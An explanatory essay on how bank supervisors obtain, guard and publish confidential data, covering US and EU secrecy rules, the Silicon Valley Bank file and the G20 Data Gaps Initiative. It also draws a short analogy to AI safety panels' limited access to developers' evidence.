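# How financial regulators share confidential data, and what AI assessment can take from it

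## How bank supervision works and why its data are secret

Bank supervisors are public authorities, either central banks or separate agencies, that license banks, monitor them and order changes when something looks wrong. Much of what they learn is confidential supervisory information, which they obtain about firms through their legal powers and may not publish, such as examination findings and ratings. Yet they regularly publish assessments of whole banking systems, and people often believe these assessments even though they rest largely on data that no reader can check.

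### A verdict on 32 banks

On June 24, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank and a supervisor of the country's large banks, announced that those banks could survive a severe recession and keep lending. It had run a stress test on 32 of them, estimating each bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical downturn. In the scenario, unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. The banks together lose more than $708 billion, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on commercial and industrial loans. Their combined capital ratio, which is loss-absorbing capital divided by risk-weighted assets, falls by only 1.6 percentage points. Sweet (2026), in *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*, reported for the Associated Press that the ratio was 12.8 percent before the hypothetical recession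 and 11.2 percent after it, compared with a legal minimum of 4.5 percent plus a buffer that varies by bank.

Anyone can look up the 12.8 percent, because it comes from accounts that the banks file and the Federal Reserve publishes. The drop of 1.6 points, however, is a projection. According to the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026) to the test, the Federal Reserve makes the projections with its own models, using data that the banks supply, mostly through regulatory reporting. The detailed loan data in those reports are confidential, so an outsider can study the scenario, the published description of the models and the results for each bank, but cannot rerun the calculation.

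There is some evidence, but not much, that people believed the 2026 result. Sweet's story presented it as a sign that the banking system would stay healthy in a major contraction. Shortly after the announcement, JPMorgan Chase said it would raise its quarterly dividend from $1.50 to $1.65 a share and buy back another $50 billion of its stock. But JPMorgan knows its own books, and banks typically announce such plans at this time of year, so its decision is little evidence of what outsiders think. The result also mattered less than usual because the Federal Reserve had already decided to leave capital requirements unchanged until 2027, by which time it intends to have revised its models in response to public comments. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this feedback would help "instill greater confidence in the stress test and its results", which suggests that the Federal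 Reserve does not take that confidence for granted.

### What a supervisor does

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, made up of 80 in loans and 20 in cash and government bonds. Depositors provided 90 of this and shareholders provided 10. That 10 is the bank's capital, the difference between what it owns and what it owes. If some borrowers default and the loans lose 4 in value, assets fall to 96 and capital falls to 6, because the bank still owes its depositors 90. A loss of 12 would leave assets of 88, too little to repay all the depositors. If the rules count the loans at full weight and the cash and bonds at zero, the bank's initial capital ratio is 10 divided by 80, or 12.5 percent, which is close to the figure for the 32 American banks.

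The least reliable number in this arithmetic is the 80, because a loan's value depends on whether the borrower will still be paying in five or ten years. The bank knows more about that than anyone outside it, but also has a motive to be optimistic. A large part of a supervisor's job is to dispute the bank's estimate.

Supervisors need a steady supply of information. The Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026), a guideline for supervisors who share responsibility for an international bank, covers the information they need before authorising a bank, regularly afterwards, and in a crisis. This includes facts, such as how a bank plans to introduce a new method for calculating its capital, and judgements, such as examination reports and assessments of the systems a bank uses to grade its borrowers. Supervisors also send examiners into the bank to verify what it reports.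 If they are dissatisfied with what they find, they can typically demand more capital, restrict dividends and, as a last resort, withdraw the bank's licence.

A bank with foreign offices has more than one supervisor. The home supervisor oversees the whole group and considers all its risks, wherever the group books them, while a host supervisor oversees the branch or subsidiary in its own country. Under the Basel guideline, a host supervisor should be able to get a promise from a visiting home supervisor that the visitor will use what it learns only for specific supervisory purposes and, as far as the law allows, will pass nothing to third parties without the host's consent.

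### How news can destroy a sound bank

Depositors can ask for their money back at any time, but borrowers repay their loans over years. Banks normally operate with this mismatch, which works unless many depositors want their money at once, as happens in a run.

Suppose the loans of the bank described above are all good, but a rumour leads depositors to withdraw their money. The bank pays the first 20 of withdrawals from its cash and bonds. After that it has to sell loans quickly, to buyers who cannot easily tell good loans from bad ones and offer, say, 70 for every 100 of face value.

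| Total withdrawn | Cash and bonds left | Loans left | Deposits still owed | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | 51.4 | 50 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 0 | 44.3 | 45 | −0.7 |

The bank has failed because half of its depositors withdrew their money, even though no borrower has defaulted. Those who stayed will bear the loss, so every depositor has a reason to withdraw early, including one who knows that the rumour is false but expects others to act on it. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalised this logic in 1983.

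Governments have weakened the incentive to run in two ways. Deposit insurance repays savers up to a limit, so most households have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Central banks can lend cash against a bank's loans, so the bank doesn't have to sell them in a hurry. Neither measure fully prevents runs. A company with deposits far above the insured limit still has a strong reason to run, and it probably follows the news more closely than a household does. Emergency lending can also alarm depositors who hear of it.

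Suppose an examiner finds that the bank has overvalued some of its loans and that its true capital is 7 rather than 10. The bank is still solvent and could rebuild the missing 3 by holding back dividends for a while. But if the supervisor published the finding immediately, it might set off the run shown in the table, with the bank starting from less capital. This risk is the main argument for secrecy. Secrecy also encourages bankers to speak more freely to examiners, and it protects the privacy of customers, whose affairs appear in loan files and who never agreed to publicity.

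There is also a serious case against secrecy. It protects banks whose depositors would be right to leave, and supervisors who noticed the trouble and did nothing. And if supervisors spoke about individual banks only when the news was good, depositors would soon take silence as bad news.

The argument that secrecy prevents bank runs is strongest for a recent finding about a named bank that can still recover. It is much weaker for old findings, and weaker still for totals across many banks, because depositors cannot tell from a total which bank to withdraw from. This partly explains how an authority can publish a judgement on the banking system without publishing most of the evidence for it. What stays confidential in practice depends on secrecy laws and on what banks must disclose to the public.

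### Ten safe banks and one hedge fund

A banking system can be fragile even when every bank in it passes inspection. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some firms spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) uses "microprudential" for the supervision of individual banks, and calls for supervisors to complement it with "macroprudential" tools, which address risks to the wider system. Microprudential and macroprudential work need different data.

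Suppose ten banks each have the balance sheet used above. Each has lent 20 to the same hedge fund, an investment fund that trades largely with borrowed money, and holds bonds worth 22 as security. An examiner who checks any one of these banks finds nothing wrong, because if the fund fails, the bank will sell the bonds for about 22 and get its money back.

Now the fund fails, and all ten banks try to sell their bonds, worth 220 in total, in a market that could have absorbed 22 without trouble. If the price falls by 35 percent, each bank collects 14.3 on a loan of 20 and loses 5.7, more than half its capital. Together the banks lose 57 of their 100 units of capital in one day. A bank that needs to borrow cash or sell loans would normally turn to other banks, but they have all suffered the same losses, and their depositors are aware of the trouble.

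The fourth bank knows about its own loan but may not know about the other nine, and an examiner who has only that bank's file may not either. Examining any one bank more thoroughly would therefore not have revealed the danger. Someone has to compare all ten files, for the same date and with the fund identified in the same way in each, to see that the fund owes 200 in total against a single kind of bond. If three of the ten banks are abroad, there may be no authority anywhere that holds all ten files.

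The example is simplified, but central banks worry about something close to it. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee describes hedge funds that borrow relatively heavily to trade government bonds and pursue similar strategies in several countries. It warns that in a severe stress, forced selling by heavily indebted investors could amplify price moves and pass the stress back to the banks that finance them. The committee thinks such selling contributed to a rise in French government bond yields in 2026, though with limited effects on other markets. It bases that view on "market intelligence", roughly what the Bank hears from people in the market, which is weaker evidence than a full set of loan files. It also describes the financing of the AI boom as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress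 more likely to spread. Even so, it judges that the UK banking system has been resilient.

### The international bodies

Banks and funds operate across borders, so supervisors have built international bodies to work through. Four of them recur throughout this subject.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the minimum international standards for banks. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by KNF, the Polish financial supervisor. The Financial Stability Board, or FSB, brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and standard-setters to look for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate the response. Sixty-three central banks own the Bank for International Settlements, or BIS, which is a bank for central banks and a forum where they cooperate. The International Monetary Fund, or IMF, advises its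 191 member countries, monitors their economies and lends to them.

None of the four has legal power over a commercial bank. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the committee has no "formal supranational authority" and that its decisions have no legal force. The committee's members decide by consensus and commit to writing the standards into their own national rules by an agreed date. A bank that falls short then breaks a national rule, and a national supervisor deals with it. Members of the Financial Stability Board likewise state in its restated charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) that they do not intend it to create any legal rights or obligations.

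The IMF has a firmer legal basis because its founding agreement is a treaty, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces. The Fund may require member countries to supply economic data, including their banks' holdings of gold and foreign exchange. But it deals with each country only through the treasury, the central bank or a similar agency, and members need not supply information detailed enough to disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. Under an American statute published by GovInfo, the president may compel any person to provide data the Fund has requested, but the government may not pass the data on in enough detail to disclose such affairs.

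International bodies therefore depend on national supervisors for bank-level data. They can request data and agree in advance on what everyone will collect, but only their members have the legal power to inspect a bank's files.

### The matching problem in AI

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models. The AI panels, international groups of experts appointed to assess AI's capabilities and risks, mostly work from published evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is one such panel's synthesis of current scientific evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. Developers often keep key information proprietary, and tests before release do not always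 predict how a system will behave in use, according to the CADE Project's summary of the report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A panel cannot compel a developer to share its test results. The Basel Committee cannot compel a bank either, but its members can, and the committee draws on what they know. Waiting for the evidence to become public is also risky. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that the chance to act may have passed before that evidence becomes conclusive, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

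## What banks must tell supervisors and what the public sees

Legislatures gave bank supervisors the power to demand evidence from banks, and in return required them to keep what they find confidential. The US and the EU have quite different secrecy rules, which affects how much an outsider can learn and how soon.

### The power to look

American banks file detailed accounts with their supervisors every quarter, and federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks at least once a year. Smaller banks in good condition can wait 18 months. In September 2026 the federal agencies raised the asset limit for this longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, an EconoTimes report on testimony by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

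Examiners inside a bank can read its loan files, board minutes, internal audits and the workings of its risk models, and they can question the staff who wrote them. The bank can't withhold a document on the grounds that it is commercially sensitive. In 2006 Congress also let banks show supervisors documents covered by lawyer-client privilege without losing the privilege against everyone else, so a bank's lawyers have less reason to hold them back.

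These powers would achieve little if banks could freely lie in their reports. Under section 1005 of the federal criminal code, anyone who makes a false entry in a bank's books or reports to deceive its examiners faces up to 30 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison. Supervisors can also fine a bank for each day that a false or late report goes uncorrected. These penalties mostly deter lying and do much less to deter optimistic assumptions. A bank probably commits no crime by assuming that its depositors will stay, even if it does so to make its risks look smaller.

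### Who owns an examination report

The Federal Reserve's secrecy rules make up part 261 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The version in force in July 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), dates mostly from a 2020 rewrite. It defines confidential supervisory information broadly, to include anything non-public that the Federal Reserve created or obtained while supervising a bank, and anything derived from that. The definition also covers any passage in someone else's papers that would reveal such information, such as a passage in a bank's board minutes that records an examiner's complaint. A bank may share papers it writes for its own business, but the Federal Reserve's copies of them are confidential.

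The Federal Reserve owns this information even when the bank holds it. The bank may show it to directors, employees, affiliates, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who have agreed in writing to protect it. It needs written permission from the Federal Reserve's general counsel to tell shareholders or depositors. A bank may not publicize its rating, whether good or bad.

A shareholder might sue a failed bank's managers for ignoring their supervisor's warnings. To get the warnings, she writes to the Federal Reserve's general counsel, names the documents as narrowly as she can, explains why she can't get the information elsewhere and promises to seek a court order keeping it confidential. The general counsel may agree if she shows a "substantial need" that outweighs the need for secrecy. If she subpoenas the bank instead, the bank must alert the Federal Reserve, appear at the appointed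 time and "respectfully decline" to hand anything over. It must still decline if a court orders disclosure, unless the order comes from a federal court that has given the Federal Reserve a chance to object.

Judges have not fully accepted this. They developed a bank examination privilege, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1992 that it protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations, not purely factual material, and that a judge can override it for good cause. In 1995 another appeals court held, in a Bankers Trust case, that the Federal Reserve had no authority to tell a litigant to disobey a court's order to produce documents. Litigants therefore have a better chance of seeing the file than journalists, who would normally use the Freedom of Information Act. Congress has exempted bank examination records from that law.

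### The Baumeister ruling

Article 53 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Directive, requires professional secrecy from everyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor. They may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, "such that individual credit institutions cannot be identified". The National Bank of Romania, for instance, publishes statistics on the country's banks as a group, with a note about this restriction. Exceptions cover criminal cases, the results of stress tests, and civil or commercial proceedings once a bank is bankrupt or in compulsory liquidation. In those proceedings, officials must still keep information about third parties who tried to rescue the bank confidential.

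The article does not say what counts as confidential. Much of the answer came from a fraud victim's request for documents. Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, and entered insolvency proceedings in 2005. Ewald Baumeister, who had lost money in the scheme, asked the German financial supervisor, BaFin, to let him see a special audit of the company, its auditors' reports, and BaFin's internal papers and correspondence. BaFin refused. In 2008 a Frankfurt court ordered it to hand over everything except trade secrets and papers relating to the British supervisor. BaFin appealed repeatedly, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court eventually asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

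In *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and its disclosure is likely to harm the person or firm that provided it, a third party, or the working of the supervisory system. An authority must apply this test as of the day it considers a request, not the day it received the information. Business secrets that are at least five years old generally lose their protection, unless the party relying on secrecy shows that they are still essential to its own or a third party's commercial position. The five-year rule does not apply to information that is secret for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy.

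Suppose BaFin holds a bank's price list for business loans and its own note on how it chooses banks for surprise inspections, both from 2019. By 2026 the price list is presumed to be out of date, and the bank would have to show why it still matters to keep it secret. The inspection note may stay secret for as long as BaFin chooses banks that way.

EU law lets supervisors read any document and question any person, but the court still saw a need for secrecy. It reasoned that firms, and supervisors in other countries, would not share information smoothly unless they trusted that it would stay confidential.

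The ruling concerned a directive on investment firms, which has a secrecy clause that closely resembles Article 53. Three months later the European Court of Justice (2018) decided two more cases. One was brought by a depositor at a failed Italian bank and concerned Article 53 itself. The court held that supervisors may have to disclose secret information to protect a person's rights of defence, or for use in civil or commercial proceedings. It left national authorities and courts to weigh the interests for and against disclosure.

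Baumeister's win was limited, because the court created no public right of access. Each EU country may still keep its supervisors' entire files confidential, or open the parts that don't meet the court's test for confidentiality. Smits and Badenhoop (2019), in *Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy*, accept that financial supervision needs secrecy but propose a reform that would unify the rules.

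The American rules contain no five-year presumption, so an examination report from 1995 is formally as confidential as one from last month. However, the Federal Reserve may release information it owns whenever it judges this necessary or appropriate, while an EU official whose information meets the court's two conditions may disclose it only in the situations the directive lists. Disclosure therefore depends more on the supervisor's judgment in the US, and more on the information's age and the harm it could do in the EU.

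### Three pillars and one Lithuanian bank

Secrecy law governs what officials may reveal. The Basel Committee's rules, which have three parts called pillars, largely determine what a bank itself must publish.

Pillar 1 is a formula that applies to every bank. A bank must hold capital of at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and at least 4.5 percentage points of that must be common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of what the formula misses, such as weak management or too many loans to one industry, and the supervisor can demand extra capital as a result. Pillar 3 is a set of standard tables in which the bank publishes its capital, risks and liquidity, so that outsiders can compare it with other banks. Supervisors read these tables too, and the Basel Committee lists them among the useful sources on a foreign bank.

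In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) conducts the Pillar 2 review of large banks every year. It gives each bank a score from 1 (best) to 4, a binding Pillar 2 requirement, and Pillar 2 guidance, which is extra capital that the ECB would like the bank to hold but can't treat as a legal minimum. Artea bankas (2025), a Lithuanian bank, announced that its requirement for 2026 would be 2.55 percent and its guidance 1.75 percent. The table applies those figures to an illustrative bank with risk-weighted assets of €1,000 million.

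| Layer | Percent | Capital, € million | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 8.00 | 80.0 | EU law, for every bank |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2.55 | 25.5 | ECB, for this bank |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.50 | 25.0 | EU law, for every bank |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.75 | 17.5 | ECB, for this bank |
| Total | 14.80 | 148.0 | |

Other buffers, which vary by country and by bank, would raise the total. If this bank's capital falls below €148 million, the ECB will want an explanation, although the bank has broken no rule. Below €130.5 million, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Below €105.5 million, it breaches its binding requirement.

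All four layers are public in Artea's case, but the guidance is public only because Artea chose to announce it. BNP Paribas, a much larger French bank, disclosed only that its guidance was between 0 and 1 percent, and reported a Pillar 2 requirement of 1.73 percent, according to Particle.news' *ECB Sets 2025 SREP Capital Benchmarks for Major Euro Banks*. The average requirement is about 2.1 percent. A reader can tell from this that the ECB found more risk outside the formula at Artea than at BNP Paribas, relative to each bank's size. Because the ECB does not publish its reasoning or the bank's score, the reader can't tell whether the cause is Artea's loans, its management or something else.

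The ECB publishes much of the rest as averages and counts. In November 2025 it reported that requirements and guidance for common equity together averaged 11.2 percent across 105 banks (ECB, 2025). The average score improved from 2.6 to 2.5. The ECB also counted five measures to deal with liquidity risk at four banks, which it did not name.

The rules have moved mostly towards publication. Until January 2020 the ECB published Pillar 2 requirements only in aggregate, although some banks announced their own. It then began listing them bank by bank, and since 2021 EU law has required large banks to disclose the figure themselves. This is consistent with Article 53, because information that a bank has already published is no longer confidential. A 2024 EU law requires the European Banking Authority to collect banks' Pillar 3 tables on one public website, so that readers needn't search each bank's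 reports.

American supervisors rely more on ratings. They grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and keep the grades confidential. The main recent move towards openness concerns stress tests. Under changes it finalised in September 2026, the Federal Reserve will publish details of its models and scenarios for comment every year.

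No euro-area bank appears to have suffered a run because of its published Pillar 2 requirement. This is mildly encouraging for advocates of disclosure, but it is a weak test of the risks, because the requirement tends to change very little and is published without reasons. In the latest round, it changed by 0.01 percentage points for Artea and 0.11 for BNP Paribas.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in the United States is a harder test, because the Federal Reserve later published part of its supervisory file on the bank. The bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion of assets when it failed on March 10, 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Pillar 1 of the Basel rules sets no capital charge for this risk on bonds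 that a bank does not trade. The rules leave it to supervisors' judgement under Pillar 2.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review records what the supervisors had found. In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash on demand. In May 2022 they added three on governance and told the bank that its "risk-management program is not effective". From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and its managers responded partly by switching to less severe assumptions. In November 2022 the supervisors told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. When it failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the draft is dated the day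 the bank failed.

Depositors saw none of this, but they could have seen most of the danger from public information. In its annual report for 2022, the bank listed bonds that had cost it $91 billion and were worth about $76 billion. Selling them would have meant a loss of $15 billion, nearly all of its $16 billion in equity. Anyone could also see that most of its deposits were uninsured. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) puts the uninsured share at 94 percent.

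The bank's accounts had shown a gap of that size for months, and most depositors stayed. Then, on March 8, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85 percent of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days.

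Publishing the supervisors' ratings would have falsely reassured depositors. Supervisors rated the bank's liquidity "Strong" in May 2021 and still "Satisfactory" in August 2022, when they finally downgraded its management. A depositor who trusted the ratings would have had no reason to leave before that downgrade, and only a mixed signal afterwards. The individual findings were a much better warning, and the bank received the liquidity findings nine months before its first downgrade. But publishing the findings might have started the run early.

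Publishing ratings might have made the supervisors even slower to act. After finding the six liquidity problems, staff questioned whether they could reasonably change a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old, even though nobody outside the bank and its supervisors would see the downgrade. If it had been certain to make headlines, they would probably have wanted even more evidence first.

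### What the released files settled

On April 28, 2023, seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its review along with more than two dozen confidential documents, including supervisory letters and examination results. The documents damaged the Federal Reserve's reputation at least as much as the bank's. In three successive annual examinations, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they raised these only as advice or in conversation and made no formal finding until November 2022. In February 2023, staff cited the bank to the Federal Reserve's board as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

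The files showed that supervisors were slow, but the reviews disagree about why. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules that followed a 2018 law, and a shift in policy that staff experienced as pressure to go easier on banks, though it acknowledged that the effect was hard to judge. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm. One reason, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, was that the Fed's own staff had carried out the first review quickly and with a limited scope. Starling's initial findings, which Bowman announced in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022, that they failed to act because of a culture of risk aversion, and that the 2018 law was not to blame. The 2023 review also describes depositors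 as "fueled by social media", while Starling found no evidence that social media started the run or sped it up.

Both reviews came from people with a stake in the findings. Michael Barr, who led the first, was criticising his predecessor's policies. Bowman had voted for the looser rules, and a letter from the Senate Banking Committee noted her vote and raised the concern that the new review was meant to shift blame away from her. When Bowman announced the findings, the Federal Reserve did not release Starling's full report. In October Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, demanded to know who had let some outside experts see it early, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*.

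Starling's first instalment mainly assessed three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). The second, which Bowman described in November, is hard to reconcile with the first. According to EconoTimes, Starling now found that supervisors had taken substantial action, which failed because the division of responsibility between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks was unclear. The two accounts could both be true if they describe different months or different people. An outsider can't check, because two dozen documents can establish a delay but probably not its cause. Establishing the cause would take internal emails, drafts and interview notes.

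### How much more to publish

The best argument for more disclosure is accountability. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific, a legal research site, and the authorities protected even the deposits above the insurance limit. Those who bear such costs have a reasonable claim to know what their officials knew. A weaker argument is that large depositors would discipline banks if they had better information. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were mostly companies with a lot to lose, yet they overlooked a $15 billion hole in its published accounts.

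The arguments against disclosure are that it could cause runs and, as the EU court accepted, that it would make banks less candid with supervisors. The second argument is easy to overstate, because a bank has to hand over its records whether or not it trusts the supervisor. But supervisors also learn from what people volunteer. In 2022 a director of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company told them that controls always lag growth, a remark that later appeared in the public review. It was revealing because the bank had just tripled in size, and the director would probably have kept it to himself if he had expected to read it in a newspaper.

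Delaying publication until after a bank has failed answers most of these objections, since a failed bank can't suffer a run. American law already goes partway by requiring an inspector general to investigate any bank failure that costs the insurance fund more than a set amount. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) appeared six months after the collapse. But such a report is an official's summary of the supervisory file, and the Federal Reserve still decides whether to release the underlying letters. A rule that made every failed bank's file public after a fixed period, with customers' names removed, would take that decision away from the people the file might embarrass.

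Such a rule could still do harm if depositors judged other banks by one bank's file. The April 2023 release offers a little evidence on this. First Republic, another Californian bank with many uninsured deposits, failed three days later, but the release is very unlikely to have been the cause, because the bank had already lost about $100 billion of deposits before the end of March.

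## Finding out which data are missing

Supervisors can demand almost any record from a bank, but they first have to know what to ask for. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, authorities often could not tell who had lent to a failing firm, or who would bear the losses on complicated securities. Since 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, has run a programme called the Data Gaps Initiative to identify such missing data and persuade its members to collect them. The programme can't compel anyone, so it relies heavily on publishing each country's progress.

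### What authorities could not see in 2008

In spring 2009 a G20 working group asked the IMF and the FSB to find gaps in financial data. Their staff began with the people who needed the data, inviting experts on financial stability to Washington that July, according to the IMF's *Summary of Key Points Made at the Users Conference*. In October the IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009) set out 20 recommendations, which the G20's finance ministers soon endorsed.

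One gap concerned credit default swaps, contracts in which a seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a borrower defaults. A bank that had bought a swap was protected only if the seller could pay, and authorities had little timely information about where these risks had ended up or how large they were. In some emerging markets, small and medium-sized exporters had taken on currency risk through derivatives booked abroad without their governments knowing. Authorities also lacked data on "crowded trades", in which many large institutions invest in the same kind of asset.

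The IMF and FSB staff did not think a lack of statistics had caused the crisis. They noted that some policymakers had been unaware of relevant figures that already existed, a problem that collecting more data would not solve. Of the new work they proposed, they gave priority to three subjects: debt and short-term funding across the whole financial system, the links between the largest institutions, and the cross-border activities of non-bank financial firms such as hedge funds and insurers.

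### From a policy question to a score

In the initiative's current phase, for example, policymakers wanted to know how much lending had moved from banks to online platforms. The FSB first defined the missing series as lending through digital platforms that commercial banks do not operate. It then designed a reporting template, which separates platforms that match borrowers with lenders from those that lend on their own account. In a 2024 pilot, ten jurisdictions filled in the template and reported about $40 billion of such loans, according to the IMF's *2025 DGI-3 Global Conference Key Takeaways* (2025). Authorities had trouble identifying the lenders and seeing how far banks were indirectly involved. The FSB added questions that countries could answer in words, and planned a larger round.

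The participating economies, currently 25, report their progress every year. An economy has closed a gap if it publishes the data on an official website. Otherwise it can answer that it is working on the gap, that the gap doesn't matter in its case, or that the gap matters but other work is more urgent. By August 2025, two economies had closed the gap on platform lending, 15 were working on it, two said it didn't matter in their case, and six had more urgent work. These figures come from the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025), the October 2025 edition of an annual progress report to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors.

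The scores are largely self-assessments, with some outside correction. For the 2025 edition, the experts leading the work on each topic made a first assessment, which stood if the economy being assessed didn't respond. In 2024, South Korea and the EU both reported that they had closed the data gap on the distribution of household income. The IMF moved them back to "being addressed" because they were not yet publishing results within the required 18 months. "Being addressed" is a generous category, since a country can qualify with a plan and some money to carry it out.

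### Three phases

The first phase, from 2009 to 2015, was mostly about concepts and definitions. In the second, which ran until the end of 2021, countries were asked to produce comparable data regularly. This phase again had 20 recommendations, but added specific targets, easier intermediate targets for countries with weaker statistical systems, and a public grid showing each country's progress in traffic-light colours.

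Some results were good. Financial soundness indicators are standard measures of the health of a country's banks and their borrowers. When the IMF began publishing them in July 2009, only 14 G20 members took part. By the end of the second phase, every G20 economy reported at least six of the seven targeted indicators, according to the IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022). Many of the world's largest banks also began to report their common exposures, which a small group of authorities can see through a data hub at the BIS.

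Other targets slipped, partly because of the pandemic. Only ten G20 economies reported commercial property prices, and only eight reported the currencies of their foreign assets and debts. Progress was also incomplete on securities financing transactions, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or shares. Hedge funds use them to borrow. Non-banks had been one of the three priorities in 2009, and twelve years later the IMF and FSB still listed them among the areas with the most left to do.

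The third phase, which the G20 welcomed in 2022 and should end in 2027, mostly covers different topics from the earlier phases. Of its 14 voluntary recommendations, seven concern climate change, two the distribution of household income and wealth, three financial technology and inclusion, and two access to data. The table totals the results for the first twelve, counting each recommendation once for each of the 25 economies.

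| Subject | Closed | Being addressed | Immaterial or not a priority | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (7 recommendations) | 27 | 116 | 32 | 15% |
| Households (2) | 9 | 23 | 18 | 18% |
| Financial technology and inclusion (3) | 2 | 48 | 25 | 3% |
| All | 38 | 187 | 75 | 13% |

Even the 38 slightly overstates progress, because four of the economies counted as having closed the gap on the carbon footprint of foreign investment supply only the data for a fallback target. The best result was for energy accounts, which 14 of the 25 economies now publish. On five recommendations, including those on digital money and climate finance, no economy has closed the gap.

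The IMF also scores each recommendation's readiness by whether it has an agreed method, source data with tools to process them, and a reporting template. A recommendation rates "high" with all three, "moderate" with two and "low" with fewer. Eight of the twelve rate high and the other four moderate. But economies have so far closed only 16 percent of the gaps on the eight that rate high, and 6 percent on the other four. Digital money rates high, although its first test collection had only begun in July 2025.

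Recommendations 13 (access to data from companies and government records) and 14 (data sharing) have no readiness score. Eleven economies reported that access or sharing had improved over the year, ten reported no change and four did not answer. The biggest change was in the EU, which amended its statistics law in December 2024 to require private data holders to make their data available for official statistics. The IMF and its partners are developing an experimental questionnaire for statistics agencies to rate their own laws, leadership, governance and skills from 0 to 100. In several economies, statisticians were waiting for a memorandum of understanding with another agency of their own government before they could see its data.

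The IMF's *The Third Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-3) Delivers Insights* (2025) announced a global conference for June 2026 and further annual reports, but the IMF does not appear to have published a 2026 report by early December. Political support may be weakening. The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, limited its priorities to deregulation, energy abundance and innovative technology, according to the Center for Global Development's *What the Data Show about the G20's Progress on Care* (2026). Those priorities leave little room for DGI-3, because half of its recommendations concern climate.

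### One code for every firm

To add up what a firm owes, someone must first recognise the firm in different sets of records. The hedge fund in the earlier example owed 20 to each of ten banks. If four banks list it as Alder Fund, three as Alder Master Fund Ltd, and three only by their own customer numbers, a computer that adds up loans by borrower will find one debt of 80, one of 60 and three of 20, instead of a total of 200.

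The remedy was the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a public 20-character code for each legally separate firm that takes part in financial transactions. The first four characters identify the issuer, the next 14 identify the firm, and the last two are check digits, calculated from the rest to catch most typing errors. The G20 asked the FSB for this system in 2011, separately from the 20 recommendations, and endorsed the design in 2012. If all ten banks record the fund's LEI, an authority that holds their files can find the 200 in seconds. The code contains no information about who has lent to whom, so publishing it poses little risk to confidentiality.

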